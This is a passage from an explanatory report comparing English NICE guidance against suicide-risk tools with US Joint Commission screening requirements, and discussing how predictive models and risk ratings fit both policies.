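| 90-day score from records, shown to a clinician | Probably not enforced if the clinician can check its basis | Applies | From August 2028 |
| Alert for danger within a day | Apply | Applies | From August 2028, or December 2027 if used for emergency triage |
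| Location alarm run by a clinic | Probably apply | Applies | From August 2028 |
| Location app that warns the family directly | Apply, but FDA may not enforce them all | Usually does not apply if the family gets the app independently | From August 2028 if sold as a medical device |

### English advice against risk tools and the US screening requirement

NICE advises clinicians not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE also advises against using them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The NICE guideline covers both children and adults who have harmed themselves. It recommends that a mental health professional assess each person as early as possible and try to understand with them why they harmed themselves. NICE expects professionals to take its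 recommendations fully into account, but does not make them mandatory.

US hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission must use a validated tool to screen patients aged 12 and over for suicidal thoughts if a behavioral health condition is the main reason for their care, so they do not have to screen a 14-year-old who comes in with a broken arm. If a patient screens positive or mentions suicidal thoughts during other care, staff must ask about plans, intent, past behavior, and risk and protective factors. These are accreditation requirements rather than laws, but the Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide* describes them as aligned with the federal conditions for hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people.

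The two policies conflict less than they seem to. The US requirement is to ask whether a patient has suicidal thoughts now and to assess those who do. NICE's advice addresses predicting later behavior and using those predictions to ration care. It also covers people who have already harmed themselves, all of whom should get an assessment whatever a screening tool shows.

The Joint Commission requires hospitals to record each at-risk patient's overall level of suicide risk and a plan to reduce it, but NICE advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. A US hospital can reduce this conflict by recording the reasons for its judgment and never using a low rating to refuse care.

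The Joint Commission's suicide goal requires hospitals to screen for suicidal thoughts with a validated tool. A model that predicts later attempts does not meet this requirement, although *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* concludes that an algorithm could substantially help hospitals meet the goal. A hospital could still use the model to choose additional patients to ask about suicidal thoughts.

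In England, even this use could go against national guidance. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, report that NHS England extended NICE's advice to all mental health practitioners in 2025 without a new review of the evidence. They also criticize the original advice, which drew on two studies of how well different professionals predicted repeated self-harm. Neither study tested whether using a tool changed patients' outcomes. NICE's committee relied mainly on its own experience, including its concern that services would deny care to people with low scores, and saw no need to recommend further research.

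That criticism weakens NICE's case that tools do more harm than good, but it does not show that the tools help. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves oppose using tools before researchers have validated them and measured their effects on care. Good evidence also supports NICE's advice against using scores to deny treatment, since many of the adolescents Hertel and colleagues' model did not flag later attempted suicide.

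Greater Manchester's version of *Self Harm and Suicidal Behaviour* supports the English position with an NHS figure that clinicians had rated 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still have been informative. If clinicians had rated 95% of all patients that way (an invented figure), the other 5% would have been nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. But a service that treated only that 5% would have left out four of every five patients who died.
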